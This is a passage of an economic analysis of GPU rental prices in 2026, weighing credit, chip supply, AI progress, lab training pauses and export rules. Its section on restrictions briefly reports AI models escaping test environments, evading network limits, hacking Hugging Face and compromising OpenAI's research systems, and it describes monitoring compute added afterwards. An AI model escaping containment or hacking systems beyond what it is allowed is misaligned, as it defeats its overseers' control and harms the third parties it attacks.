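NVIDIA has responded with a "backstop" programme that, according to SemiAnalysis, uses take-or-pay commitments to guarantee some neoclouds a minimum revenue from their chips. In the example above, a guarantee of $2.67 an hour for three years would make the loan safe even if the market price fell to $2.20. The lender then depends on NVIDIA's finances instead of the neocloud's. The guarantees let more neoclouds buy chips, which should lower rents once those chips are running. The risk for NVIDIA is that the guarantees become expensive when rents are low, when it is also likely to be selling fewer chips.

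Tight credit is a weak explanation for the rise in rents in 2026. It may have prolonged the chip shortage, but it probably didn't start it. Rents had already been rising for months in early 2026, and SemiAnalysis says chip production, not finance, limited supply at that time. Clusters also take months to order and build, so a loan refused in June 2026 would mostly reduce supply in late 2026 and 2027.

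The hyperscalers have had more room to spend, but they are using it up. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding at the same rate.

Owners recover the cost of their chips faster when rents are high. At $2.80 an hour, the owner of a B200 needs about 43 months to earn back the chip's share of the server's price, after paying for hosting and power. At $9.07 an hour, it takes about 11 months.

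### New supply and the falls of 2026

New deliveries are a poor explanation for the start of the second fall, in May 2026. The H200's price dropped first, but NVIDIA's sales of H100s and H200s had been shrinking for a year by late 2025, so a sudden increase in new H200s is unlikely. New deliveries better explain the B200's price dip in June, because customers who ordered Blackwell clusters that spring were told to expect them in June or July, although the dip was brief.

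The third fall has a stronger link to supply. It began with the B300, the newest chip on the rental market, as the supply explanation predicts. The largest users were also getting more alternatives to NVIDIA's chips. Somala and You (2026) report in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the quarter before. The new TPUs were also more powerful, so the computing power shipped doubled. A lab that gets more TPUs may rent fewer NVIDIA chips.

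Newer chips also add more capacity than their arithmetic speed suggests. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that the capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew 2.6 times. Long requests from agents were the most likely cause of the shortage. If demand for them slowed even a little, supply could catch up sooner than the number of chips would suggest.

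But steady supply growth can't explain why a price turned in a particular week. Explaining the timing requires a sudden change, and no public record shows when large blocks of B300s came online in October. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, probably wasn't the cause. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA had only recently begun shipping Rubin chips and had recorded no sales of them by the end of July. Chips that the remote-access rule frees from Chinese tenants would also add to supply, but the rule took effect only after the B300's price had been falling for a month.

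A much larger increase may come in 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes The Information's account of a JPMorgan forecast from June:

| Year | AI chips shipped (million) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10.1 | |
| 2026 | 16.3 | 61% |
| 2027 | 23.3 | 43% |

The forecast counts small and large chips equally, so it understates the growth in computing power. For new capacity to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the average chip shipped in 2027 would have to be about 1.75 times as powerful as the average one shipped in 2026. Rubin and the newer TPUs would raise the average, though perhaps not by that much.

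Expectations about 2027 should affect long contracts before they affect the spot price, because a customer who expects cheaper chips next year can refuse to sign for 24 months but still needs to rent something in the meantime. The term rates of early December 2026 implied a second-year price of about $5.26 for a B200, well below the spot price but about twice the $2.49 an owner needs to break even. At that price, buying more chips would still be profitable, so power, memory and credit would limit new supply long before low rents did.

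## Slower progress at the frontier

A change in what people expect from AI could explain the timing of the falls, which steady growth in supply can't. On this view, each new model improves less on the one before, so labs and their customers want less computing power and rents fall. Published measures of AI capability give little support to this explanation, because they kept rising quickly through all three falls.

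### The argument in steps

A frontier lab pays for a larger training run because it expects a better model. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds a fixed number of points to some measure of quality. The lab should keep adding chips until the last one costs as much as the improvement it brings. One percent more computing power is about 1.44 percent of a doubling, so at the best size:

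best spending = 1.44 × points gained per doubling × value of a point

If a doubling adds 3 points and a point is worth $1 billion, the lab should spend about $4.3 billion. At 2.4 points per doubling, the best budget falls by a fifth, to about $3.5 billion. If the stock of chips is fixed and labs are the only renters, rents would also fall by a fifth.

A company has little reason to pay more for a model that is only slightly better, so the lab that makes it earns less and can afford less computing power for the next one. Labs train and run their largest models on the newest chips, so rents on those chips should fall first. Because labs hold most of their capacity on long contracts, the effect may not reach the spot market until they let contracts expire, sublet chips or stop renting extra ones.

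The argument's weakest step is assuming that a point keeps the same value. If doubling computing power adds only 2.4 points but each point is now worth $1.5 billion, the best budget rises to $5.2 billion. Competition can also reverse the result. A lab that must gain 12 points to match a rival needs 16 times as much computing power if each doubling adds 3 points, but 32 times as much if each adds 2.4.

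### Who has made the argument

No detailed account seems to attribute any of the falls mainly to slower progress. Cheah's account of the 2024 fall mentions slower progress only as a possibility, and not as a cause of the fall. Cheah expected cheap H100s to help open models spread, "especially if there is no major leap for GPT5++", because closed models would then have less of an advantage.

Much of Cheah's account instead suggests that progress at the frontier reduced demand for rented chips. Open models such as Llama 3 had become so good that smaller companies could no longer justify training their own, and investors stopped funding new companies to do so. Clusters of about 1,000 servers, which cost more than $50 million to build, were too small for the largest developers' next models, so those developers built their own larger clusters and left the old ones for others to rent.

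The worry about slower progress became prominent only in November 2024, when The Information reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows* that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. By then, small blocks of H100s had been renting at $1 to $2 per GPU-hour for three months.

In late 2026, The Information attributed falling rents to an oversupply. Its article *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* raises the possibility that some developers had rented too many servers. Disappointing models could leave a developer with spare servers, but so could a shortage of customers.

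Demand could weaken even if progress stayed fast, because a customer whose work an older model already does well gains nothing from a better one. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) come closest to this argument in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They write that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2", Anthropic's most capable public model, and expect better models to help mainly in fields such as chip design and cybersecurity.

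### How fast the frontier moved

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even when they took different tests. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks, using a method that education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. A model earns a higher score by doing well on harder benchmarks. In simplified form, the method estimates a model's score on a benchmark as:

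share correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With a slope of 0.1, raising a model's capability from 169 to 174 lifts its score from 48 to 60 percent on a benchmark of difficulty 170, but only from 87 to 92 percent on one of difficulty 150. Progress can look slow on an easy benchmark because there is little left to gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method and proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations in progress. The same method should also detect a lasting slowdown.

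Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The top score therefore rose 20 points in 14 months, while H100 rents were mostly falling. By late October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with a score that Epoch AI later calculated as 169. That 19-point gain over GPT-5 also took about 14 months. Rents fell for the second time during this period, and progress could have slowed that summer without showing in the 14-month average.

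The third fall is the hardest to explain by slower progress. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the day after the B200's rental price peaked. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the model a score of 174, which was a record and above the trend from before GPT-6 Astra.

Small differences on the index mean little, because Epoch AI recalculates the scores as new results arrive. Lee reported 166 points for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October, Fable 5.1 was also at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.2's five-point lead is larger than these revisions of two or three points, but not by much.

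It is also unclear how much practical benefit each additional point on the ECI brings. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 isn't the same increase in ability as a step from 115 to 130. The ECI could therefore rise steadily while the practical benefit of each step shrank. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee useful work, but models still have plenty of room to become more valuable.

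METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in human working time, which is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The longest rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026, when rents were falling. These results show rapid progress, not a slowdown, although long horizons on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to other work.

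*AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A company selling shares benefits from sounding impressive, but it also faces legal risk if it misleads investors.

### Training budgets

If labs had lost confidence in larger training runs, the runs should have stopped growing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. H100 rental prices were already falling by then, so the decline began while training runs were still growing quickly.

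The public evidence for 2026 is less direct. The labs' spending on computing is growing fast, but it includes the cost of serving users, so a lab could cut back on training while its total spending kept rising.

Growth in training could slow because labs ran short of chips, even if they wanted to train more. The computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a lab whose training runs grew fourfold a year would have to increase its share of those chips by 60 percent every year, which can't continue for long. If a shortage slowed training, rents would be high. Only a slowdown that came with falling rents and unused capacity would fit the argument.

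### Model releases and B200 rents

If progress drives demand for chips, an impressive new model should raise rents. In April 2026, the venture investor Tunguz linked every major release since September 2025 to a jump in the B200's rental price, arguing that "newer models need newer chips". Investors in AI companies benefit when people believe demand is growing, although higher rents also raise many of those companies' costs.

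Tunguz marked the releases on a price chart but named only two in the text, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5. The table adds some other prominent releases from before and after April, with the rents reported for the same weeks.

| Release | Date | B200 rent | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 to 24 November 2025 | Only $0.28 above the H200 that month, and still just $2.31 in early March | No lasting rise |
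| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | $2.31 in early March, then up 114% by late April | Only if a delay of about a month counts |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Had already more than doubled, then rose 23% by 30 May | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Mid-October 2026 | Rose until 8 November, though the B300's rent started falling | Mixed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Peaked the day before, then fell 8.8% by 23 November | No |
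| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | Fell, then partly recovered by the end of the month | Unclear |

Only one of the six rows is a clear match. The list is incomplete, and brief jumps may have followed some of the November 2025 releases. But the claim is loose even for the two models that Tunguz named, because the surge in rents started about a month after GPT-5.3-Codex and before GPT-5.5. If both releases count as matches, almost any jump would match some release, since a major lab releases a model every few weeks.

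Tunguz argues that GPT-5.5 needs the extra memory of Blackwell chips because it can handle longer inputs. This does not fully explain why a launch would raise spot rents, since OpenAI runs its models mostly on capacity it has already contracted for. Spot rents would rise only if OpenAI needed more chips at short notice or outbid other renters for them. An open model should have a more direct effect, because anyone can rent a B200 and run it.

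A proper event study would choose its releases by a fixed rule, such as every model that sets a record on the ECI, and would test open and closed models separately. It would also need a rule for whether to date a release by its announcement or by when people can use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, notes that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, two weeks after Argon, but didn't yet let people use it. An announcement might change what investors expect, but users can't create demand for chips until they have access. In the spring, according to daily.dev's *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, Anthropic had limited its newest model to about 40 organisations, and Blackwell rents had risen 48 percent in two months.

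Renters also anticipate releases, so a release should change rents that day only if the model is better or worse than expected. Fable 5.2 was better than the trend predicted, and rents fell anyway. This is evidence against the explanation, but rents could have fallen that month for several other reasons, so one release isn't enough to rule it out.

There may not be enough releases for a reliable answer. Suppose that weekly changes in the B200's price typically differ from their average by 6 percentage points, and that a release adds 3 points in its first week. Averaging 16 releases would reduce the uncertainty to about 1.5 points, just enough to detect the effect. If the 3 points took four weeks to appear, the ordinary variation would be twice as large and an analyst would need 64 releases. The four-week windows would also overlap, so the releases couldn't be treated as separate tests.

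### Why progress can push rents either way

Demand for computing power is the number of tasks multiplied by the computing power each task needs. A better model can raise the number of tasks by doing work that no earlier model could. It can also do existing work with less computing power.

Suppose customers pay for 100 tasks an hour, and each task uses one GPU-hour. A new model does the same tasks with half the GPU time, which frees 50 GPU-hours. If it also makes 10 new tasks an hour possible, at 8 GPU-hours each, total demand rises from 100 to 130 GPU-hours. If it makes only 5 possible, total demand falls to 90. The model is equally good at the old tasks in both cases, and arguably represents as much technical progress.

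Both effects were large in 2026. The price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology, according to Epoch AI research described in Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*. The newsletter's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon be running, but only if they use cheap models.

A slowdown could also raise rents. If engineers stopped finding ways to run models on fewer chips while the number of users kept growing, each new user would need as many chips as the last. The argument that slower progress lowers rents holds only if losing new uses reduces demand for chips more than losing efficiency gains increases it.

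### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, expects faster progress to push rents far higher. According to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, he forecast full superintelligence in 2028 in an investor letter dated 24 November 2026. According to Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, he expects a GPU to rent for hundreds of dollars an hour, compared with about $9 for a B200 in early December.

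The forecast rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) lists some of the letter's evidence. AI agents at OpenAI now work about eight days for every day a human works, up from 0.7 in May 2025. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that by October the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI help accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Aschenbrenner expects about as much progress in 2027 as three years would bring at the 2024 pace.

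This kind of research could use many chips. Anthropic's own use of Claude took about 15 percent of its computing power in September, and token use by staff at frontier labs was doubling roughly every month. If Anthropic's internal use kept doubling while its chips and the computing power per token stayed the same, it would take up the company's entire capacity in less than three months. Anthropic would have to slow that growth, use less computing power per token, or rent more chips.

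The letter contrasts this with the view of investors who see compute as an ordinary commodity and think chips are scarce today but will soon flood the market. These investors consider a fall in rents inevitable because they also expect a limited number of tasks and more efficient models. The low annual payments on the five-year contracts described by Cape Fear Advisors fit this view, although they partly reflect a discount for commitment. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) treats the disagreement as one between Silicon Valley and Wall Street.

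Rents of hundreds of dollars an hour are hard to reconcile with the letter's revenue forecast, which puts frontier labs' combined revenue at more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. At $200 an hour, one chip costs $1.75 million a year, so $1 trillion would rent only about 570,000 chips for a year. NVIDIA had already sold about 2.3 million Blackwell chips by autumn 2025. Either rents reach that level later, when revenue is much higher, or only a small part of the market pays them.

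Self-improving AI would also push rents down in some ways. Better algorithms get more from each chip, and the letter predicts that from 2028 AI will help design chips and robots will help build data centres. Aschenbrenner's conclusion holds only if AI research and other new work increase demand for chips faster than these changes increase supply.

Aschenbrenner has a large financial stake in the outcome. His fund's largest private investment is Anthropic, and the fund also holds shares in memory makers and in Fluidstack, which supplies computing power. His wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, according to *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026). The letter predicts that NVIDIA will lose value, so the fund doesn't favour every company in the industry.

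Aschenbrenner's record supports taking the forecast seriously, but not treating it as a reliable guide to prices. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds that the predictions in his 2024 essay held up better on computing and energy than on politics. His fund was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September 2026, but it lost 65 percent in the third quarter after borrowing to bet on AI shares.

### Inferring progress from the price

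Some investors may still read a fall in rents as a sign that progress has slowed. The more often rents fall for other reasons, the weaker that evidence is. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that progress has slowed, and an 80 percent chance that rents would fall if it had. If new deliveries, resold chips and other causes would make rents fall 40 percent of the time even when progress has not slowed, seeing a fall raises the chance of a slowdown only to 18 percent.

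Direct evidence about models should then count for more than the price. If an above-trend record on the ECI is 10 percent likely during a slowdown and 50 percent likely otherwise, Fable 5.2's score brings the chance of a slowdown back down to about 4 percent. These probabilities are invented, but whatever their values, a fall in price would be strong evidence of a slowdown only if rents rarely fell for other reasons.

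An analyst who uses rental prices to gauge AI progress could also conclude that it is slowing down or speeding up, depending on the dates chosen. The B200's rental price fell 8.8 percent between 8 and 23 November 2026, but over the three months to early December it rose 40 percent on Ornn's index, from $6.38 to $8.92.

Share prices are no better as a check. In *知名科技投资人Gavin Baker谈AI暴跌*, 龙玥 reports the investor Gavin Baker's view of July 2026, when AI shares fell 40 to 60 percent. Baker spent weeks visiting companies in Silicon Valley and found no measure of the business that had worsened. One start-up that had rented Blackwell chips for about $2 an hour seven months earlier expected to pay nearly $4 to renew. Baker is an investor himself, and one renewal doesn't establish the market price, but investors were losing confidence in AI companies while at least one renter expected to pay much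 more for chips.

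## Limits on training and releasing frontier models

A lab needs fewer chips if it can't release a model or has to stop training one, even while models keep improving. In 2026, a US government order took Anthropic's most advanced public model out of use for 19 days, and OpenAI twice paused parts of its training. But rents were already falling when the government acted, and they were rising around the time of OpenAI's second pause, so these limits explain little of the year's price movements. The strongest evidence for their effect is that OpenAI held back a model shortly before B300 rents started falling in October.

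### Where the freed chips go

A lab serves a model by loading it onto chips that process users' requests. If the lab has to withdraw the model, those chips sit idle. Pausing a training run can idle thousands more. If the lab sublet them all, rents would fall just as they would if a provider had installed new chips.

Most of the chips freed by limits on training or releasing a frontier model never reach the rental market. Users who lose one model usually switch to another, which also needs chips. Researchers can use much of the remaining capacity. A lab on a take-or-pay contract pays for its chips whether or not it uses them, and it will want them back after a short interruption.

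In the invented market of 100,000 chips, 10,000 rent by the hour at $3. Suppose a lab withdraws a model that runs on 5,000 chips under contract. If the lab sublet them all by the hour, the price would drop to 50 cents. But if the lab's other models take on 80 percent of the work, only 1,000 chips are left idle. If researchers use 850 of those and the lab sublets 50, the price falls by less than 3 cents.

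A restriction can even raise rental prices. If the users move to a rival with no spare capacity, the rival might rent another 1,000 chips by the hour while the first lab's chips stay idle, which would raise the price to $3.50. Users can also switch to open models, which anyone can run on rented chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one.

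Some idle chips return to the rental market even under long contracts. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that some developers resell capacity between training runs because they pay for the servers either way. Reselling is easier during a planned gap than in an emergency, because a lab that hopes to resume training within days needs its chips ready, and most new tenants would want them for longer.

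The safeguards that labs add after a pause also use chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference computing that the company monitors. Much of that inference happens during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. If a run uses 10,000 chips and half of them generate the model's attempts, monitoring takes another 1,000, so the run needs 10 percent more chips than before the pause.

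### The restrictions of 2026

In April, Anthropic gave its new model, Mythos, to only about 40 organisations. On 9 June it released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get US approval before any foreign national used either. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law.

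The order applied only to foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government let selected US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 from 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

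OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a milder limit. The White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad release, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that at first only organisations the government had vetted would get the model, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress describes the emerging system as de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only.

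In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On 7 August, OpenAI also slowed the release of a model called Astra because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

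The autumn pause began after another escape, on 20 September, when a model in a test environment got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and the paid service for developers kept running.

On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour.

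The table sets these events against the rental prices reported nearest to them.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Rental prices |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos limited to about 40 organisations | B200 up 48% in two months, to $4.08 |
| 12 June to 1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn | B200 at $6.11 on 30 May and $4.22 on 21 June |
| From 26 June | GPT-5.6 limited to vetted organisations | B200 at $4.22 five days earlier |
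| Late July to early August | OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning | B200 flat in late July, H100 at $2.69 in early August |
| From 7 August | Extra restrictions on Astra | H100 low of about $2.50 that month, B200 at about $6.13 on 26 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation | B200 up 47% between 7 September and early November |
| From 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra held back | B300 falling from mid-October, B200 rising until 8 November |

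### Whether the June order deepened the second fall

The order can't have started the second fall, because the H200's rental price had been dropping since May and the B200's had peaked 13 days before the order.

The order could have deepened the fall in the B200's price. 许超 (2026), in *另类数据拉响警报*, reports that the price on Ornn's index was down to $4.22 by 21 June, 31 percent below its peak. That fall was about twice as deep as the H100's that summer, and it took place over a period that includes the order's first nine days.

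The B200's price on 12 June, when the order arrived, would show whether the fall sped up afterwards. If the price had dropped by the same percentage every day, it would have been about $4.91 that day. If it was actually $5.50, it fell about 0.8 percent a day before the order and 2.9 percent a day after it, which would be a reason to suspect that the order sped up the fall. If it was $4.50, the price fell more slowly after the order than before it.

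The order is unlikely to be the main cause, because the price fell too far. Suppose a tenth of the 2.3 million Blackwell chips sold by autumn 2025 were for rent by the hour and the elasticity of demand was 1. The number for rent would have had to grow by 45 percent, or more than 100,000 chips, to lower the price by 31 percent. If Anthropic had sublet 10,000 chips, the price would have dropped only about 4 percent.

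Demand also had little time to build up, because the models had been out for only three days, according to Asia Times. The potential demand was large, since Anthropic said it was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but those people could go back to the Claude models they had been using earlier that week. Some chips would become idle only if the older models used less computing power for the same requests, or if users gave up on tasks that only Fable 5 could do.

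If the order had held rents down, they should have recovered soon after 1 July. The B200's rental price rose to about $6.13 by 26 August, 45 percent above its level on 21 June. But it was flat in late July, and the H100's price didn't reach its low until August. Neither price clearly rebounded when the models returned, though OpenAI's pause in late July or the Blackwell deliveries due that summer could have hidden a rebound.

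People watching the market in June don't seem to have blamed the order either. Writing more than a week after the order, 许超 suggested that supply had loosened or demand was growing more slowly, and didn't mention Anthropic.

The order would still suit an event study well, because customers had little chance to anticipate it. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day. An analyst could compare hourly prices before and after that time, and again before and after 1 July. If the order affected prices, they should move in opposite directions at the two dates.

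The limit on GPT-5.6 is harder to connect to the fall in rental prices. The public hadn't yet used the model, so the limit couldn't reduce existing public demand. It could only delay an increase in demand, or leave idle any chips that OpenAI had set aside for the launch.

### What OpenAI did with the chips

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the best evidence on how a lab uses freed chips. After 7 August, OpenAI required researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell 59.2 percent in the following week. The number allocated to other models rose 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss.

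These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in that work. Out of every 100 chips, Astra lost about 15 and other models gained about 13, so total use fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI says researchers found other uses for the computing power they could no longer use for Astra.

Chips are harder to reassign when a shutdown is sudden. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems. Its use of computing for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams changed how they worked. Some chips may therefore have been idle for days or weeks before researchers could use them for something else.

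The effect on rents is unclear. H100 rents were near their low in August, as one would expect from a pause in training. But OpenAI was restricting its newest models, which it probably trained mainly on newer chips, and the price of one such chip, the B200, was steady in late July. By 7 September, the H100's price had risen to $3.28 and the B200's to $6.75, although OpenAI had reported the day before that some of its training was still paused.

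OpenAI itself was short of chips by then. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. GPT-6 Astra, which had already launched, was using so much computing power that OpenAI wanted to save capacity for existing customers. It had little reason to sublet chips that could serve people waiting to subscribe, although some training clusters may have been hard to convert to that use.

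OpenAI's figures cover only one week and one type of training, and they are percentages without the number of chips. The company also has an interest in showing that its safeguards worked without wasting expensive hardware. But the figures show that counting every chip removed from a restricted model as surplus would greatly exaggerate the effect.

### The autumn pause and the shelved model

The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work than the July one. It stopped training, evaluation, and any inference in which the newest models used tools. The index of completed H100 rentals reported by EconoTimes still rose 4.6 percent in the 30 days to 16 October, a period that includes the whole pause. But rents could have dipped briefly during the 11-day pause without the dip showing in the monthly change.

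The pause may have increased later demand for chips. OpenAI decided not to resume the training run in which the model had escaped, and planned to start a new one with more safeguards. If the abandoned run had used 5,000 chips for four weeks, repeating that work would take another 3.4 million GPU-hours, not counting extra monitoring.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may better explain why the third fall began. OpenAI would probably have wanted some of the newest chips to serve the model in October. The B300's rental price peaked in mid-October, while the B200's kept rising for another three weeks. Prices could have moved this way if OpenAI had reserved a large block of B300s and then given them up.

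This explanation has several problems. GPT-6.1 Astra would have replaced GPT-6 Astra for many users, so the chips running GPT-6 Astra were still needed. OpenAI had also been turning away new ChatGPT Pro subscribers for lack of capacity about five weeks before the B300's peak. It could have used spare chips to accept them, although the shortage may have eased by mid-October.

The fall also continued after OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, even though the release should have put any chips reserved for its predecessor back into use. EconoTimes reports that the B300's implied price fell another 5.7 percent in the week to 28 November. The explanation would be much stronger with proof that OpenAI sublet B300s in October.

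Limits on several labs at once could have a larger effect, because users and researchers would have fewer alternatives. According to 北京商报, Anthropic also suspended non-essential training after its models escaped from test environments run by outside evaluators. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. If every lab stopped its largest runs for months, smaller experiments might not use all their chips, and the labs would have more reason to sublet them.

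Long-term rental rates show no sign that customers expected regulators or labs to hold back new models for years. Silicon Data's 24-month rate for a B200 rose 14 percent between May and November, a period that includes the June order and both of OpenAI's pauses. Customers who expected such a delay should have been less willing to sign long-term contracts, unless they thought other demand would make up for it.

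### When scarcity causes the restriction

A shortage of chips can also lead a lab to restrict a model, which reverses cause and effect. Chatham House attributes the limited release of Mythos in April to the model's hacking ability. Anthropic gave it to selected companies and agencies so they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. An account on daily.dev also cites scarce computing power as a reason.

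Both reasons are plausible. CoreWeave had recently raised its prices by 20 percent and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that a lack of computing power was forcing the company to give up some projects. A lab short of chips might limit a new model even if it were safe, because it would have to take chips from other work to serve it.

This kind of restriction doesn't free any chips, because the lab is already using all of them and is deciding who gets the output. Rents stay high, and the lab may rent more chips to lift the limit. OpenAI's freeze on new Pro subscribers in September worked the same way.

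Mixing the two kinds of restriction would distort a study of rents, because labs are most likely to ration access when chips are scarcest, which is also when rents have the most room to fall. For example, if the B200's rental price swings between $4 and $6 and labs limit access whenever it reaches $6, the price will usually fall after a new limit even if the limits have no effect.

The June order and OpenAI's two pauses are less vulnerable to this problem. A security concern prompted the order, and escapes from test environments prompted the pauses, so their timing probably didn't depend on rents. Scarcity could still have affected how long the pauses lasted, because a lab loses less by pausing training when it can use some of the chips to serve customers who are waiting for capacity.

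### Usage data that would measure the effect

Daily records of how each lab used its chips would settle most of these questions. For the June order, the most useful figures would be the number of chips Anthropic used for each model, by chip type, from the start of June to mid-July. For example, if Fable 5 had been running on 20,000 chips and Anthropic moved 19,000 of them to its other models, at most 1,000 were left for research or subletting.

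If rival labs' records showed that their traffic jumped on 13 June and dropped back after 1 July, the remaining users had moved to those labs. The labs' rental records would then show whether they met the extra demand with spare capacity or by renting more chips. If total use across the labs fell instead, the order had reduced demand.

OpenAI could answer the questions about its pauses by publishing the number of chips behind its percentages and extending the figures to all its training and inference. The number of chips it sublet or stopped renting matters most for rents, because an idle chip that OpenAI keeps doesn't add to the supply on the market. For the third fall, OpenAI would need to publish how many B300s it had set aside for GPT-6.1 Astra and what it did with them after 28 September.

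## Limits on who may rent advanced chips

A government can lower rents by barring some customers from renting chips, because owners then have to find other customers for the same machines. On 19 November 2026, the United States issued a rule that restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The rule came too late to have started the third fall in rents. Data centres that already serve these companies have until February 2027 to comply. The rule may eventually free about 1 gigawatt of capacity, roughly 3 percent of the world's stock.

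### How excluding customers lowers rents

In the invented market, suppose that Chinese companies rent 2,000 of the 10,000 hourly chips and would do so at any likely price. If a rule excludes those companies, the price falls from $3 to $2, as it would after any other equal loss of demand.

This effect is easy to count twice. The loss of the Chinese companies' demand and the release of their 2,000 chips are the same change, so an analyst who both subtracted 2,000 chips from demand and added 2,000 to supply would wrongly predict a price of $1.

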